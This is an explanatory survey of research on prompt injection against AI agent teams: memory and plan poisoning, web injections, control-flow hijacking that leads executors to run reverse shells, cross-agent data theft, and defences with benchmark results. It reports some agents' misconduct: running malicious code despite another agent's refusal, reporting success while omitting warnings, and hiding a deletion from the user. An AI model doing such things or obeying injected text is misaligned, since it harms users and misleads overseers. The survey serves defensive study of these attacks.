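Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025), in *Context manipulation attacks*, tested how two web agents behave once hostile text is already in their working records. They describe an agent's context as

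c = (p, d, k, h, P)

where *p* is the user's request, *d* is outside data such as web pages, *k* is fixed knowledge, *h* is the interaction history and *P* is the stored plan. Ordinary indirect injection changes *d*. The researchers instead changed *h* in Browser-use, which chooses one step at a time from its history, and *P* in Agent-E, which has a separate planner.

The researchers wrote the changes directly into the agents' stored context. This simulates an attacker who can reach poorly protected storage on the user's device or at a cloud provider, or who controls a malicious browser extension. It doesn't show that a web page could insert the same text into a plan.

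The first test gave Agent-E 15 cases for each of four attacker goals and ran each case five times. When the added steps were related to the user's task, the agent gave the attacker's chosen opinion 94.7% of the time and promoted a chosen product 78.7% of the time. It gave a chosen wrong answer to a factual question 18.7% of the time, presumably because it could check the facts. It sent out personal data 35.6% of the time, or 53.3% when intermediate steps connected this to the user's task. Steps unrelated to the task never succeeded in the factual or personal-data cases, which suggests that the planner compares its plan with the user's request.

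The second test used 45 browsing tasks across nine domains, with personal data as the target. Without defences, attacks through hostile pages and attacks through corrupted records each succeeded more than 80% of the time against either agent. The researchers then added safety instructions and put markers around web content. In Agent-E, attacks through pages then succeeded far less often, but attacks through corrupted plans still succeeded 46% of the time. In Browser-use, attacks through corrupted history still succeeded 63% of the time.

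The agents ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. More important than the rates is the reason for the gap, which is that the markers labelled text from a page as untrusted, but the added steps were in the plan. A defence applied where web content enters won't necessarily protect against content that has already got past it.

### Memory that lasts between tasks

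Magentic-One discards what it learns when a task ends, which limits how long a hostile page can affect it. Fourney and colleagues saw this as a weakness because their agents had to keep rediscovering how to use the same websites, and they listed long-term memory as future work.

Many agents already have memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) distinguishes short-term memory, which lasts for one session, from long-term memory, which an agent stores and retrieves in later sessions without checking where an entry came from. It reports an average success rate of about 50% for attacks on the memory of two agents.

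Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, followed a single hostile passage through five memory systems. They added it to one tool result in an agent's first task, then let the agent do ordinary tasks in new sessions. A model judged whether the memory held the passage exactly, in reworded form or in part. These are the results for GPT-5.6 Luna on sequences of tasks of the same type, with attack text that the researchers had not yet refined:

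| Memory system | Runs in which memory stored the passage | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks that met the attacker's goal | Runs with at least one such task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% |

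Most of the systems stored the passage almost every time, so the differences came mainly from what they retrieved. In one banking run, Graphiti had stored the hostile text word for word, but its search returned only short facts about how things were related, without that text. Mem0 uses a model to extract facts before storing anything, which may explain why it stored the passage less often.

The passage could also spread. An agent that retrieved and acted on it might save a record of what it had done, creating a second entry with the same effect, so deleting the original would not necessarily end the attack. When Yang and colleagues refined the attack text for each memory system, the share of later tasks that met the attacker's goal rose by 2 to 31 percentage points.

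Harmless material made the attacks less effective. In a test that mixed several types of task and began with about 50 ordinary conversations in memory, the attacks succeeded in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never with Letta. But the successes were spread across many runs, so with Memora, 45% of runs still contained at least one. The tasks came from AgentDojo's simulated applications, so these figures don't measure how often attacks succeed against agents browsing the live web.

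### Injected instructions on the live web

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, measured how common prompt injections are on real websites. They searched about half of the October 2025 collection from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. This sample covered 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). Two reviewers then sorted the 27,860 matches, in groups where possible, to remove tutorials, news stories and other pages that only discussed prompt injection.

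This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000. The researchers also searched Censys and Shodan, two services that scan for computers connected to the internet, which brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. The added results can't improve the estimate of prevalence because the researchers retrieved only matches from these services.

The injections had a wide range of aims, and some had more than one:

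| Apparent aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce junk | 8,894 |
| Stop the reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 |
| Replace the model's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source, review or job candidate | 1,521 |
| Obtain hidden instructions or secrets | 13 |

Site operators write many of the injections found on web pages to keep automated visitors away. In the Common Crawl data, operators had placed 81% of the injections, while comments and other user posts accounted for less than 2%. Instructions left by outsiders in reviews are a realistic threat, but they were rare in this sample.

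About 87% of all the injections were invisible to human visitors. Roughly half were in HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends with a page. WebSurfer's reply does not include these headers, so many of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues counted would probably never reach the orchestrator of a system like Magentic-One. The injections also tended to persist. Of the affected pages that the researchers found in an archive from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection.

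The count is a lower bound because it misses disguised wording, most text in other languages, instructions inside images, pages behind a login, and sites that show hostile text only to AI agents. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis that found malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

To test the injections, the researchers asked 13 models to summarize pages containing 100 of the injections, with each page in four formats. Models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of runs on plain text and 1.1% on HTML, which preserves signs that text is hidden. Small models followed it in 8% of plain-text runs. Raw server responses had the lowest rate, 0.2%, partly because many were too long for the models to process. WebSurfer's replies resemble the plain-text format, but the experiment tested only summaries, not whether an agent would go on to take a harmful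 action.

Two other cases had a more obviously criminal purpose. The security firm Zscaler described them in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, and Mascellino (2026) covered them under the same title in Infosecurity Magazine on 6 July 2026. In the first, scammers created a site that looked like documentation for a Python library and filled it with keywords to raise it in search results. Hidden text and metadata presented a $3 licence key, payable by card or cryptocurrency, as the solution to an error. The second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden text meant to make AI systems recommend it as the genuine one.

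Zscaler tested both sites on an agent running each of 26 models in turn. For the payment scam, the agent had a payment tool and no spending limit, but no real money. Four models paid: two versions of Meta's Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the DeBank test, two models accepted the fake site when they didn't have the real one for comparison, and none did when they had it.

These tests show that the payment scam can work on some models when they have unusually generous permissions, but not that anyone's agent has lost money to it. The scammers' cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the site requested, and Zscaler suspects they came from earlier attacks. Even a payment of the right amount could have come from a human developer, since the site offered them the same worthless key.

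## How a malicious page can redirect the other agents

A browser agent without a tool for running code can't run shell commands, whatever instructions a web page contains. But in a multi-agent system, a page can still cause commands to run if it influences the orchestrator. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) named this attack control-flow hijacking in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*. In such an attack, untrusted content changes which agents or tools the system calls, or what it has them do.

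### A true report of a false error

Triedman and colleagues use "metadata" to mean status reports, error messages and progress updates, as distinct from the content agents return. In their attack, the attacker writes page content that looks like metadata. It resembles a technical failure and describes a step that would supposedly fix it.

In the museum task, the third museum's site failed to load and the orchestrator looked for another way to reach it. Suppose an attacker had controlled that site and served a false error instead, with a supposed remedy that involved downloading and running a file. The run could then continue like this:

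| Agent | What it does | Why the step looks normal |
|---|---|---|
| WebSurfer | Returns the text of the page | Its job is to report what it finds |
| Orchestrator | Records an obstacle and calls the Coder | A failed step calls for another approach |
| Coder | Writes a program that fetches and opens the file | The request came from the orchestrator |
| ComputerTerminal | Runs the program | It runs whatever code it receives |

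WebSurfer's report is accurate, since the page did contain that error. The false statement came from the attacker, but the orchestrator receives it from a worker it has reason to trust. Triedman and colleagues compare this to Hardy's confused deputy. The worker relays the attacker's request, which reaches the orchestrator as the output of a trusted agent.

Their formal definition describes a system as a graph of agents, A₁ to Aₙ, joined by connections. The output of each action helps determine the next one, and the whole run forms a chain called an action trace. A document d′ is a hijacking attack if the trace takes this form:

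A₁ acts → … → Aₙ reads d′ → attack trace

The run is ordinary until the system reads the malicious document, and then the system carries out the actions the attacker specified until the run ends. A check of the orchestrator's first plan would therefore find nothing wrong.

### Why separate tools don't prevent it

Magentic-One divides tools among its workers, which limits what each worker can do directly, but the orchestrator can call all of them and has to act on their reports to be useful. A page that influences the orchestrator can therefore reach every worker's tools.

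Taking the command line away from WebSurfer means the attacker's request has to pass through the orchestrator. This extra step isn't much of an obstacle, because WebSurfer's replies mix its own words with the site's and the orchestrator can't tell them apart.

Removing a worker entirely gives more protection. A system that only summarizes pages doesn't need an executor, and without one, a malicious page can't cause code to run this way. The museum task is harder to protect by removing a worker because it needs both web pages and a program.

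### The 2025 experiments

Triedman and colleagues tested three open-source frameworks with near-default settings. In AutoGen, they tested Magentic-One's ledgers, the selector and the round-robin team. They also tested CrewAI's default orchestrator and MetaGPT's Data Interpreter, which runs code in a notebook. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, but the Gemini models didn't work with CrewAI.

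In the main web attack, the user asked the system to visit an address and describe what was there. The page led the agents to download a file, which the system then ran. The file contained a reverse shell, a program that gives a remote attacker a command line on the victim's machine. The researchers ran 60 trials for each pairing of a model and an orchestrator, ten for each combination of three styles of false error and two wordings of the user's request. They had changed the executor to record the attempt and stop before running the attack code.

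The table gives attack success rates. The last column shows baseline results for three injection templates from earlier work. A dash means there is no figure.

| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Published average | Older templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| AutoGen, selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% | 64% | – |
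| AutoGen, round robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% | 58% | 1% |
| CrewAI | 62% | 43% | – | – | 53% | 0% |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% | 45% | 0% |

The published averages range from 45% to 64%, but some don't match the model rates listed beside them. Simple averages of those rates would range from about 49% for MetaGPT to 77% for round robin. The attack often worked, but the published averages are not a reliable way to judge which framework was safest.

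The same systems fetched a harmless web page 86–100% of the time, depending on the model, so for some combinations the attack succeeded about as often as ordinary browsing.

The models' safety training didn't prevent these attacks either. GPT-4o refused 72% of the time when the user directly asked for a reverse shell and never opened one, but it opened one in 58–90% of runs when the attack came from a web page. This is probably because no agent was asked outright to open a reverse shell. Each had a smaller task, such as fetching a file or getting past an error, although the attack code itself was undisguised.

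Success rates varied across other versions of the attack. When one page held both the false error and the attack code, AutoGen's average rates fell to 19–22%. They were 27–36% when the page was a screenshot with no readable text, an attack that a text-only filter would have missed. With a malicious file already on the user's computer, the averages were 58–77% in AutoGen and CrewAI but 3% in MetaGPT. Attempts to steal personal data, which the researchers tried only in CrewAI, succeeded 3–65% of the time, depending on the models and whether the attack came from a file or a web page.

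All four models date from 2024, and newer ones resist at least some attacks far better. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, October 2026) tested models without defenses in a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded 0.0% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 1.5% against Claude Fable 5, compared with 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 36.1% against GPT-4.1. Those tests used AgentDojo's attacks, so they don't show how the newest models would respond to a false error written for a particular framework.

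### When one agent refused

In several runs, an agent recognised the danger and the system went ahead anyway. In one CrewAI run, the orchestrator reasoned that running the file might be unsafe and decided to read it safely. It created a dummy file and read that, then noticed this wasn't the file the user had asked about. It went back to the original and ran the attack code.

In an AutoGen run, the Coder refused and told the user how to protect the computer. The file-reading agent then gave an example of the dangerous command, labelled as something not to run, and the executor ran it.

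CrewAI's coding agent sometimes noticed that the code was malicious and added warnings to it, but reported success to the orchestrator without mentioning the warnings. The orchestrator then told the agent to run the code.

Triedman and colleagues show that such runs can happen, but don't give a rate. They can happen because of the system's design. One agent's refusal doesn't stop the others, and an orchestrator may treat it like any other lack of progress and try a different way. Magentic-One's agents had responded to a failed login in much the same way, with no attacker involved.

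Persistence also led one AutoGen system to run an attack file by accident. After it finished describing a harmless file, it kept going without being asked and found the attack file in the same folder.

### Is hijacking a form of prompt injection?

Triedman and colleagues argue that hijacking differs in kind from indirect prompt injection because it targets the messages that coordinate several agents rather than the reasoning of a single agent. Their main evidence is that the older indirect injection templates almost never worked on systems where hijacking succeeded about half the time.

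But the comparison changed both the kind of attack and how closely the text was tailored to its target. The older templates were generic commands to drop or postpone the user's task. The hijacking texts resembled error messages, and the researchers adapted them to each framework, specifying which agent should do what. CAISI's tests on a single agent showed that tailoring alone can make a large difference. The near-zero baseline may therefore be due to the older templates' generic wording as much as to the kind of attack.

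In the round-robin team, a page can't change which agent goes next, but the attack still succeeded in 60–100% of runs, depending on the model. Hostile text that one agent had read changed what the others wrote and ran on their turns. The attack therefore doesn't depend on fooling an orchestrator into choosing the wrong worker. It still counts as hijacking under the formal definition, which covers actions as well as agents.

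Other researchers see hijacking as one form of prompt injection. *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*, a July 2025 post by the security company Trail of Bits, describes it as a variant that targets control flow. Peters-Gill and colleagues treat it as something an indirect injection can cause, and use the term "boundary laundering" for the step in which one agent's untrusted data becomes another's trusted instruction. Even the AutoGen run in which the Coder refused fits this view, because it started with one of the older templates.

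The evidence favors treating hijacking as a form of indirect injection, because the hijacking texts contained instructions and reached the systems through material that the agents fetched for a user. Hijacking differs from other indirect injections in where the harm appears. A test that checks only whether the browser agent obeyed the page could pass a run in which that agent faithfully reported a false error and the executor then ran the attacker's code.

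A false notice that a login has expired could change the orchestrator's next call without telling any agent what to do, so this kind of hijacking might fall outside the usual definition. The 2025 experiments don't show how often such a notice would work on its own, because the texts they used also gave instructions.

### More ways to reach the code agent

Trail of Bits reproduced the basic attack in Google's Agent Development Kit, a framework that Triedman and colleagues hadn't tested. The system had an orchestrator, a web agent and a code agent. In the first demonstration, the user asks for a summary of a page, and the page leads the web agent to pass work directly to the code agent. The framework lets one worker hand work to another, so this attack doesn't require the orchestrator to misjudge anything.

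In another demonstration, a malicious page gets the web agent, which can save the user's preferences, to save a false one about when to call the code agent. The false preference takes effect later, when the user asks about a different page. Someone who inspected only the second visit would see the web agent apparently following the user's wishes.

In a third case, the code agent creates a web page, and visiting it changes how the web agent delegates from then on. Each agent's output becomes the other's input, so an attack that starts with one page can set up its own next stage.

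Trail of Bits also gave the web agent a security check for text from web pages. Hostile text in the web address got past it because the check was designed only for attacks from the pages. The post gives no success rates, so these demonstrations show that the routes exist in one framework but not how reliable they are.

### One injection, several agents

In 2024, Lee and Tiwari described "prompt infection", in which injected text spreads much like a computer virus by getting each agent to repeat it to the next. According to Triedman and colleagues, such text led systems running on GPT-4o to take harmful actions more than 80% of the time.

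*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, February 2026) showed that a single injection can get several agents to do different parts of one theft. The system tested had an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent that sent emails. The database held a public table and a private one containing employees' social security numbers. The database agent could read the private table only when the user had permission to see it.

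An attacker without that permission couldn't get the numbers by asking for them. Instead, the attacker placed text in the public table and waited for someone with permission to ask an ordinary question, such as which department a colleague worked in. The attack then had four steps:

1. The database agent reads the hostile text while looking up the answer.
2. It retrieves the private numbers, which the current user is allowed to see.
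3. Its reply leads the orchestrator to call the notification agent.
4. The notification agent emails the numbers to the attacker.

The access control worked as designed throughout. It confirmed that the user had permission, but it couldn't check whether the user wanted the numbers.

Naik and colleagues wrote ten attacks, each in two versions, one of which used knowledge of how the database was organised. They combined these with five ordinary questions and three database sizes, and repeated every combination ten times, for 3,000 runs per model. A run counted as a success only if the right data reached the attacker's address. They report the expected number of user questions for each successful theft, and the ranges below cover the three database sizes:

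| Model | Attacker knows the database's structure | Attacker does not know it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4–6 | 7–9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–17 | 14–20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17–23 | 34–56 |
| o4-mini | 500 on the smallest database, no successes on the others | No successes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No successes | No successes |

Four of the five models were vulnerable to at least one attack, though attacks on o4-mini succeeded only once in 3,000 runs. Keeping the database structure secret helped the two most vulnerable models only a little.

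Claude Sonnet 4 lost its perfect record when the researchers changed the setup. They removed the notification agent and altered the attacks to try to copy the private data into the public table. Attacks written without knowledge of the database's structure never worked on a Sonnet 4 database agent acting alone. With a Sonnet 4 orchestrator above it, they worked about once in 78 questions on the smallest database and once in 450–500 on the larger ones. These rates are low, but they show that testing a model as a single agent isn't enough to predict how it will behave in a team.

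The attacks also disrupted ordinary work, which might alert a user. On the two larger databases, GPT-4.1's accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 92–98% to 62–65% when the hostile text was present.

The injection in these tests sat in a database field, and the researchers left out how an attacker would put it there. They suggest it could arrive in a customer complaint that a company files automatically. A browser agent that saved web page text to a shared database could have the same effect, although they didn't test one.

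### Success rates by point of entry

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, a threat model from September 2026, Paul and Nandy estimated how well different kinds of attack work depending on where they enter a system. They listed 14 attacks in four categories and tested them on a team of six agents that analysed financial documents. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024.

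For each attack, they prepared 50 hostile texts. When a text failed in early rounds, they rewrote it to get past the agents' safety instructions. They reported the highest success rate among the three models, counting an attack as successful if an agent did something outside its permitted role.

| Where the attack enters | Attacks tested | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own input | 3 | 19% |
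| Content returned by tools | 4 | 43% |
| Messages between agents | 4 | 31% |
| The orchestrator's coordination | 3 | 28% |

These figures are closer to a worst case than an average. Each comes from whichever model did worst, so the 43% may combine the weaknesses of different models and not describe any single system. Rewriting the texts that failed also raised the rates, although a real attacker might do the same.

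Some attacks in the third row begin with an agent that an attacker has already compromised, so 31% may be the chance that the second step succeeds once the first has worked. The categories also overlap. If a page misleads a browser agent and the agent's report then misleads the orchestrator, the attack could belong in any of the last three rows.

The paper gives an overall rate of 4.2% with all defences in place, but its category figures imply about 3.2%, so its arithmetic isn't fully reliable either.

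These older models remained vulnerable to every type of attack tested even when they were instructed to stay within their roles, and attacks worked better through content from tools than through the user's own input. The results don't show how likely a web page is to take over a browsing system built on current models.

### When a second agent checks the page

A second agent added to check the first one's work can obey the same injection. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, September 2026) describes one such case.

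The user asked for Python programming advice from a local web page, which also contained an instruction to delete a file. The orchestrator ran on MiniMax-M3 and its workers on the older MiniMax-M2.5. The first worker fetched the page, deleted the file and returned the advice. The orchestrator then sent a second worker to verify the result. This worker also fetched the page, confirmed the title, headings and topics, and carried out the deletion instruction. The final answer gave the user the advice without mentioning the deleted file.

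The second worker checked whether the summary was accurate, and it was. The worker didn't rely on the first one's account, which normally makes a check more trustworthy, but it read the same hostile text, ran on the same model and could also delete files.

The test was partly artificial because, in every task, Mao and colleagues secretly gave one of the four workers a risky goal, which in this case was the attacker's. But two workers obeyed the page, so at least one did so without a secret instruction.

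In another of their cases, four workers running on GLM-4.7 read a page with an instruction to change a phone number in the user's contacts. One worker identified the instruction as an injection, but another had already changed the number. The orchestrator did not send a worker to check the contacts file, and the wrong number stayed there.

These cases come from a set of 27,826 valid runs on 16 combinations of orchestrator and agent software. When another worker's evidence contradicted the risky advice, the orchestrator still acted on it 72.0% of the time on average, with systems ranging from 48% to 100%. A language model judged the runs, and its labels agreed fairly well with those of human experts on a sample of 96. Every task included a worker with a risky goal, so the 72.0% figure doesn't measure how often ordinary systems go wrong.

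In tasks where the orchestrator consulted all four workers and received contradicting evidence, the harm spread in 13.4% of cases when the correction came before the first action and in 56.5% when it came afterwards. The orchestrator also kept preferring the risky advice more often when the correction came from a model of the same family (24.0% of tasks) than when it came from another family (3.3%). The tasks in each group may have differed in other ways, but both results fit the Python case, in which the check came late and from an identical model.

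In tests with MiniMax-M3, requiring a check before any action improved six of the eight measures in two of the three agent programs. It made six worse in the third, OpenClaw, which often failed to return the workers' safer answers to the orchestrator.

### What a weaker worker leaves out

Developers often give reading jobs to cheaper models, and this can hide an attack from a stronger orchestrator. When Naik and colleagues put Claude Sonnet 4 in charge of workers running on GPT-4.1 mini, the theft succeeded about once in every 6 to 16 questions. The database agent had paraphrased the hostile instruction, so Sonnet 4 did not receive the wording that would have revealed the attack. When they swapped the models so that Sonnet 4 read the database, the attacks rarely or never worked.

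In November 2026, Wang and Mannby found a similar effect with newer models (*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*). They used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to answer 180 questions from a folder of files about fictional events. The folder also contained forged records, which had implausible dates and lacked the catalogue line found in every genuine record. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 5 accepted the forged answer once when it read the files itself, but 75 times when it delegated the reading to Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model. When it delegated to a second copy of Opus 5, it never accepted the forged answer.

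Opus 5 mentioned the missing catalogue line in all 180 runs in which it read the files. Haiku's reports included that warning in only 96 runs. Opus 5 still accepted the forged answer in 21 of those 96, so it was less careful when it read a report about the files than when it read the files directly.

The effect depended on the forgery. A simpler one, presented as an official correction, fooled Opus 5 in 31 of 180 runs even without delegation, and it fooled the orchestrator of OpenAI's Codex in 172. The attack didn't work in a code repository, where a quick search could settle the question.

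These were local files, and the harm was a wrong answer, not a redirected call. But every system that Wang and Mannby tested resisted explicit injected instructions, while false records without instructions often succeeded. Current models may therefore be better at recognising instructions on a page than at doubting plausible statements. An orchestrator that relies on workers' status reports has to judge such statements at every step.

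## Training models and filtering pages to resist injected instructions

A developer who already runs a team of agents can try to protect it without changing which agent calls which. The developer can train the models to resist injected instructions, mark web text so that a model can recognise it, or have a separate program remove or flag instructions before the model reads the page.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

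In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) argued that models were easy to hijack because they often gave the developer's system prompt the same priority as text from users and third parties. They set out an explicit order of priority and trained models to follow it, using automatically generated examples in which instructions of different rank conflicted. They report that this greatly improved resistance, even to kinds of attack that were absent from training, with little loss of ordinary ability.

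*Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) breaks this kind of training into four steps. The developer defines the privilege levels and their order, such as system above user above data, and builds training examples with conflicting instructions. The developer then changes the model so that it receives a signal marking each token's level, and trains it to follow the instruction with the higher privilege. The paper hypothesizes that a signal added only at the input loses some of its effect as it passes through the model's layers.

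Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, published a training method of this kind together with trained models that anyone can download. Untrusted text gets its own message type, separate from system and user messages. Each training example takes an ordinary request with some data and plants an unrelated request in the data. In one, the user wants a recipe, and the data contains the name of a dish followed by a question about the history of yoga. The preferred answer, *y_w*, is what the original model writes when the planted request is absent. The rejected answer, *y_l*, is what it writes in response to the planted request alone. Training minimises this loss:

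L = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Here *x* is the input with the planted request, π_θ is the probability the model in training assigns to an answer, and π_ref is the probability the original model assigns to it. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β scales the comparison. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from mistakes like the recipe with yoga towards the plain recipe.

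An earlier version, SecAlign, usually put the planted request at the end of the data, so models learned to ignore the last instruction, even when it was the user's. On AgentDojo, Llama 3.3 70B completed 59.8% of ordinary tasks before SecAlign training and 6.2% afterwards. Chen and colleagues moved about half of the planted requests to the start and used the model's own answers as training targets. The new version completed 84.5% of the tasks, and attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time, down from 14.7%. They can't fully explain why it did better than the original model, and the other models they trained did not improve this way. On WASP, a web-browsing test, attackers never reached their final goal, and the model completed 59.5% of ordinary tasks, down from 62.2%.

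Those attacks were fixed in advance. Chen and colleagues also ran a simpler test without tools, using an automated search for attacks with full access to the model's weights. These attacks succeeded 47.1% of the time, compared with 98.1% for the original model. The researchers conclude that prompt injection is not solved.

The method also depends on the surrounding software to label untrusted text correctly. That is easy when an agent opens a page, but harder when WebSurfer reports to the orchestrator, because the report mixes the agent's words with the site's. If the software passes on the report as a trusted message, the training gives no protection. If it labels the whole report as untrusted data, an orchestrator trained to ignore instructions in data might also ignore WebSurfer's genuine request for FileSurfer to open a PDF.

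Correct labels don't fully solve the problem either. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) cites research showing that models may infer who is speaking from the form of a text instead of its source. A page that imitates the format of a user's message could therefore gain some of a user's authority, even if it is correctly labeled.

### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting needs no training. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes a version tested at Microsoft, in which software alters outside text before the model receives it. The system prompt explains the alteration and tells the model not to follow instructions in the altered text.

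The simplest alteration, delimiting, puts a symbol at each end of the text. Datamarking replaces every space with a special character, so the mark appears throughout the document. Encoding rewrites the text in a standard code such as base64, which capable models can read directly.

Hines and colleagues generated 1,000 documents, each with an instruction to reply with a single keyword, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo summarize them. Without a defense, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time. Delimiting halved that rate, datamarking reduced it to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to zero. Encoding also made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at ordinary tasks, but GPT-4 handled encoded text well. The researchers advise against delimiting because more effective methods are also easy to implement. They also warn that an attacker who learns the system prompt can add false delimiters.

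Google engineers tested marking on email by inserting a marker every eight characters into the sender, subject and body. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that this helped mainly by breaking up the tokens in the attack's trigger phrases. The markers may therefore have made the attack harder for the model to recognise as an instruction without teaching it where the text came from. The researchers expected the defence to work poorly in some languages.

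In a browsing system, text markers also can't cover words inside a screenshot. When WebSurfer summarizes a marked page, the summary loses the marks unless the software adds them again.

### Removing or flagging instructions first

A classifier returns a score or a verdict on a piece of text. The developer then decides whether to block the text, warn someone or let it through. A filter returns an edited version of the text.

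In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to delete injected instructions from untrusted data and return the rest. The filter also needs the user's request as input, because harmless text often contains commands, such as an email with a to-do list.

The researchers started with 19,000 ordinary examples and made three versions of each with a simulated attack. The filter learned to copy clean text unchanged and to remove the planted text from the attacked versions. Early filters replaced the deleted text with made-up text or repeated themselves endlessly. The researchers fixed this by adding training examples that ended abruptly and a special marker for the end of the data.

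They then compared defences for GPT-4o on AgentDojo. These are the attack success rates for the two strongest of their four fixed attacks, one that posed as an urgent notice and one that added details about the user and the model:

| Defence | Urgent notice | Notice with added details |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | 42.5% |
| DataSentinel, a classifier | 36.7% | 36.6% |
| PromptGuard, a classifier | 25.9% | 35.7% |
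| Spotlighting with delimiters | 32.1% | 30.9% |
| Repeating the user's request after the data | 21.8% | 18.9% |
| PromptArmor, in which GPT-4.1 finds instructions for deletion | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| DataFilter | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The spotlighting result applies only to the weakest form of spotlighting. Across three benchmarks, DataFilter reduced the average attack success rate from over 40% to 2.2% and lowered utility by about one percentage point.

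PromptGuard's results on another benchmark, InjecAgent, suggest that some classifiers rely on familiar wording to detect attacks. Without a defence, the basic attacks succeeded 34.4% of the time, and adding a stock sentence demanding priority raised this to 38.6%. PromptGuard reduced the success rate to 0.1% for attacks with the added sentence, but only to 33.8% for those without it.

DataFilter handled both versions well, but Wang and colleagues didn't test it against attacks that a program had optimised to defeat it, and they acknowledge that the most sophisticated attacks may succeed. The filter is itself a language model that reads the hostile page. Because anyone can download it, an attacker can also practise against it in private.

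Filters can delete too much or too little. In Li and colleagues' tests, a checkout page's request to log in is a third-party instruction that the agent needs. A false closing time contains no instruction, so a filter that keeps information relevant to the task would probably keep it. A false error message might survive for the same reason, since an agent trying to open a page needs to know why the page failed. Many published defences have performed worse under adaptive testing.

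### A public competition against 13 models

The security firm Gray Swan ran a three-week competition in which people tried to hijack AI agents for a share of $40,000. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues published the results in March 2026 as *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

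In each scenario, the participant could write text in one place that an outsider might control, such as an email, a code comment or an advertisement. They could read the conversation up to that point and knew which harmful action the agent had to take. In most scenarios, the agent also had to hide what it had done in its final reply. Ordinary code checked the action in 39 scenarios, and a language model judged the reply in 34.

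Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across all the models, attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time when agents used tools, 3.1% when they operated a computer's graphical interface and 2.5% when they wrote code. In the computer-use scenarios, which are the closest to browsing, the rate was 16.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.1% for Opus 4.5. Even against Opus 4.5, at least one attack succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios used in the main rounds.

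These percentages count every attempt, including the many that participants never submitted for judging. Of the 67,634 they did submit, 12.8% succeeded. The rates therefore depend partly on how people used the website. Participants also knew more than most real attackers would, and Gray Swan asked developers to switch off their usual filters. But each attacker had only one turn to hijack the agent, so the results don't cover attacks that build up over a conversation.

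Several of the developers helped design the competition, and Anthropic, whose model had the lowest rate, proposed it. The website hid the models' names from participants, so attackers are unlikely to have avoided the Claude models.

Dziemian and colleagues also included the 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign model, grouping it with the other downloadable models, which they describe as generally less robust. Fixed attacks had low success rates against it, but it was not among the most resistant models when people could keep revising their attacks.

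After the competition, the researchers replayed 2,679 successful attacks against every model. Those that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time against each of the other models. One group of nearly identical texts had succeeded in 21 scenarios against nine models. The researchers suspect a weakness in how developers train models to follow instructions, since the same text worked on models from different companies.

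### Developers' figures for newer models

In some tests, prompt injection succeeds much less often against newer models. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, gives a single-attempt success rate of 0.43% for computer use, compared with 17.8% for Opus 4.6. For browser use without extra safeguards, one attack in 148 succeeded. Digital Applied (2026) reports that adaptive attacks on the coding agent of Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8.

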